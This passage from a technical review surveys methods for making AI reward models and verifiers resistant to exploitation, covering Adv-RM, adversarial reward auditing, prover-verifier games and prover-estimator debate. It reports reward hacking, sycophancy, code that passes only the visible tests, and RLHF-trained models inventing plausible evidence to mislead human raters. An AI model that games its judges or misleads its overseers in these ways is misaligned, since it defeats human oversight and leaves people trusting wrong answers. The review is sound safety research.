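Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, speed up the search by training a policy specifically to find exploits. Their method, Adv-RM, has to solve an awkward problem first. An attacker should look for answers that score highly and are bad, but without an answer key or a person, nothing tells it which answers are bad. Bukharin and colleagues use a second reward model for this. If $R_1$ is the score from the judge under attack and $R_2$ the score from the other one, the attacker's reward is

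$$R_{\text{adv}} = \begin{cases} R_1 - \lambda R_2 & \text{if } R_1 > T \\ R_1 - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$T$ is the average score the judge gives to an ordinary policy's answers to the same question, and $C$ is large enough that missing this threshold is always worse than passing it. The weight $\lambda$ was between 8 and 12.

With $\lambda = 10$ and $T = 0$, an answer that both models score at 1 earns the attacker −9, while one that the judge scores at 0.5 and the second model at −2 earns 20.5. The attacker therefore learns to write answers that get a passable score from the judge and a very low one from the second model. When the two scores were weighted equally, the attacker's success rate in a simulated setting fell from 93% to 16%, probably because it could then earn a high reward with answers that both models scored well, but to different degrees.

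Bukharin and colleagues attacked three of the leading reward models of the time. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the attacker's answer above an ordinary answer that was actually better. For comparison, they tested a policy trained in the usual way on the reward model's score, but for three times as long as was beneficial. Four annotators, who didn't know which method had produced which answer, assessed 50 pairs per method, and two language models assessed 128.

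| Reward model attacked | Success, people deciding | Success, DeepSeek-R1 deciding | Success, Llama 405B deciding | Ordinary over-training, people deciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

Many of the answers that fooled the judge had faults any attentive reader would notice. The largest model was nearly as easy to fool as the mid-sized one, so size alone gave little protection. These rates are for an optimised attacker and are a poor guide to how often a judge errs on ordinary answers. In the last column, which is closer to normal practice, the judge preferred the worse answer in about one pair in five.

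Language models put the attack's success rate at 24% in the middle row, while people put it at 83%. Part of the gap comes from the procedure. A language model's preference counted only if it chose the same answer when the two appeared in the opposite order, so an inconsistent verdict was recorded as a failed attack. Bukharin and colleagues also suspect that the attacks fooled the language models assessing them, so using one judge to measure another's failures risks undercounting them.

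To repair a judge, they paired each exploit with an ordinary answer that scored above average, and labelled the ordinary answer as better without asking anyone to compare the two. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the training data and trained a new reward model from scratch. Then they trained a new attacker against it and repeated the process. After two rounds the attack stopped working.

This is a fairly lenient version of the frozen-verifier test, because the final attacker used the same method as the earlier ones. The method heavily penalizes the attacker for answers that both reward models overrate, so training steers it away from the flaws they share. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM can miss such answers.

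Within that limit, the repair helped. Policies trained on the repaired judge kept improving for two to three times as many steps before their quality fell, though the best quality they reached was only slightly higher. The score on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test for reward models, rose from 83.3% to 84.0%, so a developer who looked only at that test would have seen almost no benefit. The extra training tripled the computation for the whole process, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours. Adding more than about 1,000 exploits made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the exploits were too similar.

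In the simulated setting, a large reward model stood in for human raters as the measure of true quality. In the realistic setting, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 405B and the 70-billion-parameter reward model filled that role, so no person rated the policies trained with the repaired judge. The policies hadn't trained against those three models, so their agreement is some evidence of quality. But two of the three had already proved easy to fool, one as a target and the other as an assessor.

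### A second model that audits the first

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, leave the flawed reward model as it is and train a separate classifier, the Auditor, to recognise when a policy is exploiting it. The Auditor reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability $A$ that an answer is genuinely good. Its opponent, the Hacker, is a policy rewarded with

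$$R + \lambda\log A$$

minus a penalty for straying too far from normal text. Here $R$ is the reward model's score, so the Hacker gains by scoring well and by looking genuine.

The Auditor needs examples of exploits, but a high-scoring answer from the Hacker may simply be good. Beigi and colleagues therefore start from a pair of answers that people have compared. They measure the cosine $C$ between two directions in the reward model's activation space, one from the rejected answer to the preferred answer and the other from the rejected answer to the Hacker's answer. They also calculate $G$, the amount by which the Hacker's score exceeds the preferred answer's, divided by the score gap between the preferred and rejected answers. They count the Hacker's answer as an exploit if $(1-C)\,G$ is large.

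For example, let the rejected answer score 1, the preferred one 2 and the Hacker's 4, so that $G = 2$. If $C$ is 0.9, the result is 0.2 and the Hacker's answer looks like a real improvement. If $C$ is 0.1, the result is 1.8 and it looks like an exploit. This method is fallible because an answer might be better for a reason that the original pair doesn't illustrate, so the Auditor could learn to treat unfamiliar kinds of good answers as likely exploits.

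The two models train in alternation, with several measures to prevent cycling. Part of the Auditor's training data comes from a store of old exploits, weighted towards those it still has trouble detecting. The Hacker trains against a slow-moving average of past Auditors, which takes around 200 updates to catch up with the current one, so the Hacker can't exploit a momentary weakness in the Auditor. After a warm-up, the Auditor updates only when the Hacker is getting past it. If the Auditor improved too quickly, it would rate every answer as equally suspicious, and the Hacker would have no signal to learn from.

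Beigi and colleagues then freeze the Auditor and train a new policy on the reward $R \cdot A^{\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ sets the severity of the penalty. An answer that the Auditor considers fake gets a reward close to zero. This works only if $R$ is positive. If $R$ were −2, suspicion would raise the reward towards zero. They test the method on three base models, and the results for Llama 3.1 8B are typical.

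| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Cheating on code | Code problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Reward model alone | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Reward model with Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

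Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and cheating means passing the visible tests without solving the problem, as classified by GPT-4. Hidden tests measure how many problems the policy solved, and they are about as good an independent check as this kind of work has.

Beigi and colleagues attribute Adv-RM's weaker results to its two reward models learning from the same data and sharing the same biases. If raters tend to prefer responses that agree with the user, both models will score such responses highly, and searching for cases where the models disagree won't find the problem. Beigi and colleagues ran this comparison themselves and may have tuned their own method more carefully. The row below Adv-RM's separates the effect of the Hacker's exploits from that of the Auditor. Retraining the reward model on those exploits helped, but keeping a separate Auditor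 helped considerably more.

The paper justifies freezing the Auditor by arguing that an ordinary policy puts milder pressure on it than the Hacker did. This is doubtful, because the logarithm of the new reward is $\log R + \gamma\log A$, so the policy also gains by scoring well and looking genuine. Its position is almost the same as the Hacker's, except that the Auditor is no longer trained to respond. The second stage therefore amounts to a test of a frozen verifier, and the policy partly succeeds as the attacker. Its rate of cheating on code is far below the 56.9% without an Auditor, but almost five times what it was before training.

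Beigi and colleagues also found that a Hacker trained only to cheat on code became 22.5% more sycophantic, although it was not rewarded for sycophancy. An Auditor trained in one area also helped suppress exploits in others. If exploits in different areas have something in common inside the reward model, a judge might learn to resist tricks it has not seen, but a policy that learns to exploit one flaw may also learn to exploit others without being trained to.

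### Training a judge alongside the policy with an answer key

When people speak of a policy and a judge improving together, they often mean results like *RL Tango* (2025), which has a friendlier setting. A generator with 7 billion parameters solves mathematics problems. A verifier of the same size, but initially worse at mathematics, writes a verdict on each step and on the whole solution. Both learn by reinforcement learning in turns, with three updates for the generator and then one for the verifier.

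The verifier earns its reward when its final verdict matches the answer key. The generator earns one reward when its final answer matches the key and another, weighted by $\alpha$, for steps that the verifier approves. In the main setup, $\alpha$ starts at 0.1 and decays to 0.001, partly to reduce the risk of reward hacking late in training. By the end, the verifier's approval adds almost nothing to the generator's reward.

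Average accuracy on five sets of competition problems was 46.1% after 200 generator updates, compared with 37.0% for the same reinforcement learning with the answer key alone. On four kinds of task outside mathematics, the averages were 61.1% and 57.6%. The paper also reports that accuracy doubled on the 2025 AIME, from three of its 30 problems to six. The verifier averaged 43.9 at finding the reasoning errors in ProcessBench, compared with 32.6 for a model of the same size and family without this training and 52.7 for a general-purpose model with 70 billion parameters.

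At the start of training, the generator got most problems wrong, so the verifier soon learned to get a high reward by rejecting everything. The remedy was to give solutions in the rarer class more weight, in inverse proportion to the square root of the class's size. In a batch with 90 wrong solutions and 10 right ones, each right solution counts three times as much as each wrong one.

A test on a simple letter puzzle, using 1.5-billion-parameter models, shows why the generator and verifier both have to keep learning. The verifier soon stopped improving when the generator was fixed. When the verifier was fixed instead, its bad feedback held the generator back for the first 20 updates, and the generator ended up performing worse than one trained without a verifier.

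*RL Tango* offers little evidence about soundness, though. The paper argues that sampled, written verdicts are harder to exploit than a fixed numerical score, but nobody tested this by freezing the verifier and training a generator to fool it. Randomness makes an exploit less reliable on any single attempt but doesn't remove it, because training responds to the average reward over many samples.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that when models had no answer key and generated all of their own reward signals, they often failed to develop a reliable judge, and that some outside data on human preferences remained necessary. The survey also describes APO, which trains the reward model and the policy alternately as opponents in a min–max game, without new human labels at every step. It warns that the two may settle on a form of reward hacking that is harder to see. Training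 would then appear to have succeeded, because the judge would give high scores and no longer find faults.

### What a retrained judge may lose

Retraining a judge on a policy's output also gives the policy some influence over what the judge learns. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) study this in *Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation*, using verifiers that learn from transcripts of debates between two language models. One debater is an adversary that defends the correct answer, so every label in the training data is right, but it can still choose which evidence to present and how to frame it. In their example, the debate is about whether some code works, and the adversary's arguments shift the verifier's beliefs about whether the same code is secure.

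The researchers built two question sets, with 222 and 101 items. Each item pairs a question monitored during training with a hidden one about the same material. They compared frozen copies of each verifier, with 8 to 20 billion parameters, from before and after training. Verifiers trained on adversarial transcripts could maintain their performance on the monitored questions and answer the hidden ones more accurately than verifiers trained on honest transcripts. Yet the auditors found more rewordings of the hidden questions on which the adversarially trained verifiers had got worse.

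Those two findings are compatible because the audit measures changes in the verifier's confidence rather than counting wrong verdicts. It divides the drop in the probability the verifier assigns to the correct answer on the hidden question by the rise in the probability it assigns to the correct answer on the monitored question, and reports damage when the ratio exceeds a threshold. A verifier can therefore fail the audit while still answering correctly, or after only a small drop if it gained very little on the monitored question. The result is better evidence of shifted confidence than of dangerous mistakes, but average accuracy would not have shown the shift.

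If an audit tests $t$ random rewordings and finds no failures, then at least a share $\eta^{1/t}$ of rewordings is safe, with confidence $1-\eta$. For example, it takes 59 clean results in a row to be 95% confident that at least 95% of rewordings are safe. That result covers only one question and one way of generating rewordings, and it still allows up to one in twenty rewordings to fail. Training would push a policy toward those failures.

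## What carries over to a judge of values

The theorems about leading verifiers aren't specific to mathematics or code, so in principle they apply to a value judge too. They assume a correct label for every case, some judge in the allowed class that gets every label right, good answers that come with evidence the judge can check, and a policy no stronger than the provers the theorem covers. School mathematics comes close enough to meeting these assumptions for training to help. Values fit each of them less well, and the assumption about labels is probably the biggest problem.

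### Labels that record approval

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* counts a solution as correct when its final answer matches a key. Kirchner and colleagues would like to extend the method to data on people's preferences, and say it needs only a finite set of labels. "Approved" and "rejected" are a finite set, so the mathematics still applies. But these labels record what raters did, so a judge that is sound by them never accepts an answer that raters would have rejected, though it can still accept a bad answer that they would have approved.

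Suppose a developer samples 100 answers. Raters approve the 50 good ones and reject 48 of the 50 bad ones, but they approve the other two bad ones, which are flattering. A judge that fits these labels perfectly has a precision and recall of 1.0. If raters would treat new answers the same way and the judge keeps matching them, it counts as sound against every policy.

How far a policy then moves towards flattery depends on the scores. With the usual penalty of strength $\beta$ for straying from a reference policy, the best policy multiplies the frequency of each answer by $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$. If raters like flattery a little more than good advice, and the judge has learned to score it higher by $g$, the optimised policy produces the two in the ratio

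$$\frac{\text{flattering}}{\text{good}} = \frac{2}{50}\,e^{g/\beta}$$

| $g/\beta$ | Flattering share of approved answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 3 | 45% |
| 5 | 86% |
| 10 | 99.9% |

Weakening the penalty moves a policy down this table without any change in the judge, which agrees perfectly with the raters throughout.

A judge that only accepts or rejects has $g = 0$, and flattery stays rare among the answers it approves as long as good answers are common. On a hard question, flattery may be common. If only one sampled answer in 100 is good and two are flattering, two thirds of the approved answers are flattering. If the policy can't write a good answer, every approved answer is flattering.

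If the labels count flattery as correct, adversarial training against the judge doesn't reveal the problem, because it uses the same labels. Training rewards the helpful prover for flattery but not the sneaky prover, which is rewarded for convincing answers labelled wrong. The frozen-verifier test would also show no failures.

Random mistakes are much less harmful. If raters approve one bad answer in fifty through lapses of attention unrelated to the answer's content, the judge can't predict which ones they will miss. The best it can do is give every bad answer a 2% chance of approval, so the policy can't raise its score by choosing one bad answer over another.

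### People who approved more wrong answers after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured systematic errors of this kind when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was the standard way to finish training a model. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, they distinguished three quantities: whether an answer was correct, whether a person with limited time thought it was, and the automatic score used in training. They chose tasks with known answers so that they could catch the raters' mistakes.

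In a reading task, a 7-billion-parameter model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for it. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each output. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. The false approvals in the table come from questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the rise.

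| Task and source of the training score | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after | All verdicts mistaken, before | All verdicts mistaken, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments on the same task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

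People's approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. The trained reading model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but often passed every test the students thought of. In one example, its program passed 26.8% of the full test suite and the untrained model's passed 58.3%, yet only the untrained model's program failed the students' tests.

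The reading raters had three minutes for passages averaging about 5,000 tokens, which is more than most people can read in that time. Their error rate was above 40% on a two-way choice, not far from guessing. Giving raters more time would not necessarily fix the problem. The task-specific reward model had learned from people who judged without a time limit, and false approvals rose about as much with it as with the general one. The experiment can't separate errors in those people's labels from errors the reward model made in learning them.

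The programming score came from test results, not a learned judge. Wen and colleagues noticed that people mostly wrote a few simple tests, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests in the suite. This score correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as people's verdicts correlated with one another (0.63), and better than true correctness did (0.49). A judge built to predict these raters should therefore rely more on the simple tests than on true correctness. Models rewarded for true correctness misled people far less often.

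Two later studies of newer models support the 2024 result, but only indirectly, because neither measured people's false approvals before and after training. Beigi and colleagues found in 2026 that training on a reward model alone roughly doubled sycophancy, and Zhu and colleagues found that preference training made some wrong answers harder for model raters to reject.

### Whether any judge could get every label right

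Even with perfect labels, the realisability assumption would be in doubt, because a judge's only inputs are the question, the answer and any evidence the policy supplies. Two people might send the same message asking whether to move home to look after a parent. The same reply could be good advice for one and bad for the other because of facts neither mentioned, so no function of the text could label both cases correctly.

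Disagreement among people has the same effect. If 70% of thoughtful people would approve of an answer, a judge trained on individual verdicts does best by outputting 0.7, and its loss never reaches zero. Hammond and Adam-Day's counterexample is then relevant, because without a perfect verifier, making the verifier the leader no longer guarantees soundness. Their remedy is to use worst-case loss, which requires someone to identify the cases the judge gets most wrong.

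A developer can remove some of the indeterminacy by defining the label more narrowly, for example as "at least 60% of this panel would approve after a day's discussion", which is either true or false. But choosing the panel and threshold is a value judgment, and the game provides no basis for making it.

### Evidence, and what the policy knows

In Hammond and Adam-Day's general definition of a prover–verifier game, the prover could solve every case by itself and the verifier could not. That assumption is reasonable for code. A policy may well know more than its judge about hospice care, but it's much less clear that it knows better than the judge which advice deserves approval. If it doesn't, it has no such knowledge to pass on to the judge.

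Some knowledge is also hard to put into words. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognising a face, which people do easily without being able to explain to others how they know whose it is. Similarly, a reader may see that a letter of condolence is cold without being able to point to the sentence that makes it so. A judge that required reasons would either reject a warm letter or learn to accept reasons made up afterwards.

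Other claims about the same letter are easy to check, such as whether it gets the dead person's name right or mentions something the bereaved person asked people not to mention. The assumption about evidence therefore holds for only some parts of a value question, which is one reason to try splitting such questions.

### Policies that outgrow the test

Kirchner and colleagues define soundness only against provers from the same model family as the helpful prover. They want to know whether one system can trust another of a given size, architecture and training method, so the verifier only has to withstand the kind of model whose answers people use. But developers may reuse a value judge on the next policy, which might be larger or trained for longer.

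In mathematics, researchers could repeat the attack because the answer key works just as well on a new model's solutions. For values, each repetition needs new labels on answers a stronger policy has optimised to look good. Wen and colleagues' raters became less accurate at judging such answers, so the test becomes less reliable as the policy improves.

### Learning to check where answers exist

Kirchner and colleagues expect that training on varied subjects could carry over to subjects without labelled answers, but they trained on a single dataset and didn't test this.

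The idea is more plausible if the judge learns what good ratings look like from people, and learns from the game only how a policy gets approval it hasn't earned. Invented sources, skipped steps, misplaced confidence and appeals to the reader's vanity turn up in mathematics, law, medicine and programming. A judge that has learned to give these no credit in many subjects where answers can be checked might also give them none when the question is how to treat a difficult relative. A policy that has had to show its evidence in those subjects might keep doing so here too. Beigi and colleagues found that an Auditor trained in one area helped suppress exploits in others, which is modest support for this.

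Wen and colleagues report a less encouraging result. Earlier researchers had trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, that could detect flawed programs from a deliberately backdoored model almost perfectly. Wen and colleagues' improved version did little better than chance on programs from their own RLHF model, whose flaws came from ordinary training instead of being planted by researchers. They tested only one probing method, and a judge trained through many rounds of attack might transfer better. But the probe failed even within programming, without having to transfer to questions of values.

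A judge that is good at checking claims may reject every invented statistic and still approve a carefully argued answer that gives too little weight to what the person wants. But manipulative advice often relies on factual tricks, so removing those would be worthwhile even if the ability to weigh considerations had to come from somewhere else.

### Splitting a question without hiding the flaw

In recursive debate, two models break a hard question into smaller ones until a person can settle what remains. "Is this good advice about caring for a dying parent?" might become questions such as whether the advice describes hospice care correctly and whether it accounts for the family's finances. One model, A, divides the question and answers the parts, and its opponent, B, picks a part to dispute.

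The difficulty is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it arose in debate experiments. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into parts so hard that nobody can find the error. For example, suppose a large number $x$ is the product of two secret primes, and both models can use a quick test to see that $x$ is not prime. A claims that $x$ is prime anyway, divides the numbers between 1 and $x$ into ten ranges, and says none contains a factor. B knows that at least one of these statements is false, but finding it would mean factoring $x$, which may be practically impossible, so A will probably win if B has to pick one statement to challenge.

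*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, removes the need to pick. Alice, the prover, still divides the claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, only says how probable the possible combinations of true and false parts are. Alice then chooses the part on which to continue, and says whether Bob has put its probability too high or too low. Her reward at level $k$ is

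$$r_k = \rho^{-k}\, a_k\,(s_k - p_k)$$

Here $p_k$ is Bob's earlier probability for the current claim, and $a_k$ is $-1$ if Alice calls it too high, $1$ if she calls it too low and $0$ if she accepts it. A trusted program draws truth values for the claim's parts from Bob's new estimates, then sets $s_k$ to 1 if those values make the claim true and 0 if they make it false. If Bob gave the claim 90% but his estimates for its parts imply 30%, Alice gains an average of 0.6 times the factor in front by having said "too high". Bob always loses the amount Alice gains. Levels count down to 0, where a person's verdict replaces $s_k$, and the factor makes each level worth $\rho$ times as much as the one before.

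In the example with $x$, suppose one range contains a factor. Bob can say that exactly one of the ten statements is false and that each is equally likely to be false. He then gives each statement a probability of 90%, but gives the claim that $x$ is prime a probability of 0. These estimates are consistent, and since Alice can't tell which statement is false either, she can't bet against any of them at a profit.

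### Order of play and stability

The prover leads this game, whereas the theorem of Anil and colleagues relies on the verifier leading. Bob has to follow because the proof of soundness constructs him from Alice, repeatedly correcting his probabilities until she has no test that could tell them from the truth. He needs only moderately more computation than she does, provided each claim has few parts. For $q$ parts, the computation grows in proportion to $q\,2^{3q}$, and the exponential factor alone is 512 for three parts and about a billion for ten. The construction shows only that a suitable Bob exists. Nobody could carry it out, because each step uses the true answers, so training has to find him some other way.

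The trusted parts of this system are the person's verdict and the payoff rule, and developers fix both before either model trains. In that sense, the prover still has to adapt to a standard it can't change.

An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is *stable*. This means that if each part has at most an $\epsilon$ chance of being wrong, the verdict on the whole has at most a $\rho\epsilon$ chance of changing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that most studies of a drug find it effective. If two thirds do, then $\rho = 4$. The other values in the table follow from their definition.

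| Argument | $\rho$ | Honest prover's guaranteed payoff with $d = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Majority claim, 90% of studies agree | 2.25 | about 1/26 |
| Majority claim, two thirds agree | 4 | 1/256 |
| Ten requirements, all of which must hold | 10 | 1/10,000 |
| Majority claim, 51% agree | 51 | about 1/6.8 million |

The payoff is $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of levels, and when it is tiny, a training run needs an enormous number of debates to detect it. Close cases therefore need many more debates than clear ones. This is a problem for judging values, because people mostly want help with close cases. Moral rules can also behave like the ten requirements. If advice is good only when it meets every rule, such as being honest, respecting the person's consent and avoiding harm to third parties, then each added rule raises $\rho$.

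Stability matters only for completeness. If Alice has no stable argument, a true claim may fail, but a false one still can't win on average. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected an error in the main theorem. The error came from defining stability by conditional probabilities, and the new definition uses the overall probability that each part is wrong. Under the theorem's conditions, Alice answers more than a fraction $1-5\epsilon$ of questions correctly at any equilibrium she leads, where $\epsilon$ now limits how often the conditions may fail. This is an average over questions, so she may still get a rare kind of question wrong every time.

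### Doubts about splitting up values

Prover–estimator debate takes people's verdicts on the smallest parts as the truth. Stability gives limited protection against occasional mistakes. If people misjudge each part 1% of the time and $\rho$ is 4, the error could grow to 4% after one level and 64% after three. Stability gives no protection against a part that people reliably get wrong, because the chance of error there is close to 1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error as an open problem.

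Asking raters smaller questions may reduce such errors, but the evidence is mixed. If asked only whether anything in the conversation supports an answer's praise, a rater who enjoys the flattery might still notice that nothing does. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, by Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, recounts experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

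A deeper objection is that the theorem assumes a rule for computing the verdict on a claim from the verdicts on its parts. For a computer program, that rule follows from what the program does, but for advice about a dying parent, it would have to settle how much the family's exhaustion counts against the parent's wish to stay at home, which is most of the original question. One could give people the verdicts on the parts and ask them for the overall judgment. That is probably easier than judging the whole answer without those verdicts, but it brings back the broad judgment that splitting the question was supposed to avoid. An answer can also pass the check on every part and still steer the reader through what it emphasises.

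Guan and Hou tried to train small models on this game and failed, which is a practical reason for doubt. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces something close to his best response. They also point out that developers can tell from Alice's average payoff whether training has worked. This would be very useful when there is no answer key, but a high payoff could also mean that Bob is badly trained or that people's verdicts are wrong.

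### Verifiers written by hand

Another response to unreliable learned judges is to use a fixed, hand-written verifier instead. In the Self-Proving Models of Amit and colleagues, as Zhang, Foster and Sedoc describe them, a model learns to convince such a verifier that its answers are correct. A badly trained model may fail to prove correct answers, but it can't get false ones accepted more often than the verifier's known error allows.

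To check, for example, that 12 is the greatest common divisor of 84 and 60, a verifier can confirm that 12 divides both and ask the prover for integers $a$ and $b$ such that $60a + 84b = 12$. The prover might reply with $a = 3$ and $b = -2$. Any number that divides both 60 and 84 must divide the left-hand side, so it must also divide 12 and can't be larger. Optimising the prover can't produce an accepted proof that the answer is 6, because $60a + 84b$ is always a multiple of 12.

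Nobody knows how to write such a rule for "people would approve of this after reflection". The rule would have to test for a property of the text that a short procedure can check and that no bad answer has. A written list of criteria doesn't qualify if a language model decides whether an answer meets them, because the model is still open to attack. Even when people translate an informal claim into something a program can check exactly, the translation may be wrong. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc note that in formal proofs, the theorem a computer verifies may not be the claim its author had in mind.

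Hammond and Adam-Day think learned verifiers are more likely to scale to practical systems. For judging values, a mixed approach seems more sensible. A fixed program can confirm that a quotation appears in the cited source, or that a dose is within a published range, and a learned judge can assess the rest.

### What a human verifier would need

People could also do the checking themselves. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc work out what this requires when a person questions a model about a fixed claim, stops at the first failed check, and accepts once enough checks have passed. Let $q$ be the highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly executed check, however the model replies. Let $c$ be the lowest chance that the person executes the check correctly. Then a false claim passes each check with probability at most

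$$\bar q = 1 - c\,(1-q)$$

The person accepts after $n$ passes if $\bar q^{\,n}$ is no greater than the tolerated risk $\delta$. The chance of accepting a false claim is then at most $\delta$, whatever strategy the model uses. A true claim is accepted with probability at least $(ac)^n$, where $a$ is the lowest chance that an honest model gives an adequate reply.

The running example is a conference schedule that a model claims is free of conflicts. Before questioning the model, the organiser writes out every requirement from the schedule, then checks some at random. With 20 requirements, a false claim fails at least one, so $q$ is 0.95. According to the formulas, if the organiser is right 99.9% of the time and tolerates a 5% risk, 59 passes are enough, and a true claim from a fully reliable model succeeds at least 94% of the time. If the organiser is right 95% of the time, 62 passes are necessary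 and the guarantee for a true claim drops to 4%.

Several small checks can still beat one large one. In a worked example about multiplying matrices, the paper compares redoing the whole calculation with five quick random checks that take the same total effort. The bound on false acceptance is 6.2% for the full calculation and 3.3% for the five checks, though the five checks reject slightly more true claims. But the figures for mental effort are assumptions, and halving the assumed difficulty of the full calculation brings it within the 5% target too. The paper's experiments used language models as both prover and verifier, so they don't provide a measured value of $c$ for people.

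Each of these conditions is harder to meet for value judgments. The theory covers only statements that are definitely true or false. It also needs a list of requirements such that every bad answer fails at least one. If a bad answer can satisfy the whole list, then $q$ is 1 and passing even a thousand checks adds no evidence. The value of $c$ must also hold whatever the model has said so far. Wen and colleagues' raters became less reliable as the model trained, so a figure measured on ordinary answers may be much too high for optimised ones.

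### Consequences for design

The claims below are inferences from work on mathematics, code, reading questions and reward models. No experiment described here has tested them on a judge of reflective approval.

Careful labelling is probably most useful on the answers an optimised policy gives. In the flattery example, a random sample of 100 answers contains two cases of the problem, while 100 approved answers from a moderately optimised policy contain 86. Raters need more time and help than usual with these answers, or they will repeat the original mistake. Wolf and colleagues found that judges improve when labels from every round are kept, which suggests adding the new labels to the old data. If the game has separate helpful and sneaky provers, the data should include both good and bad answers in each prover's style, since the OpenAI verifiers seem to have learned style where it predicted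 the label.

Developers could mix questions with known answers into the raters' work and track how often raters approve wrong answers as training proceeds. Wen and colleagues' results show why this would help, since approval rates alone would have looked like progress. A rise in false approvals would be a warning about the value questions too. A flat rate would be weaker evidence that raters are judging those questions well, since people may be easier to mislead when they have no facts to check against.

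A failed hand-written check should probably block approval. If it only lowers the score, a policy can make up the loss by scoring well with the learned judge, and so win approval despite failing a sound check. If people also check a policy's claims at random, they should fix the full list of checks before they start questioning the policy, so that its replies can't change what they check, as in the schedule example.

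It also seems wise to let the judge answer that it can't tell. Kim and Lee treat correctness and checkability as separate properties. An answer about values might likewise be good without anyone being able to show it, and prover–estimator debate is designed to reject true claims that lack a stable argument. But a policy rewarded only for demonstrably good answers may learn to avoid difficult subjects, so developers would have to check for bland answers as well as flattering ones.

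Anyone who claims that a judge is sound should report how large the attacking policy was, how long it was trained and what access it had to the judge's weights. Kirchner and colleagues' verifiers, for example, faced attackers from only one model family. A developer who moves to a stronger policy would need either to repeat the attack with that policy and new labels, or to keep the policy close enough to the old one that the earlier test still applies.
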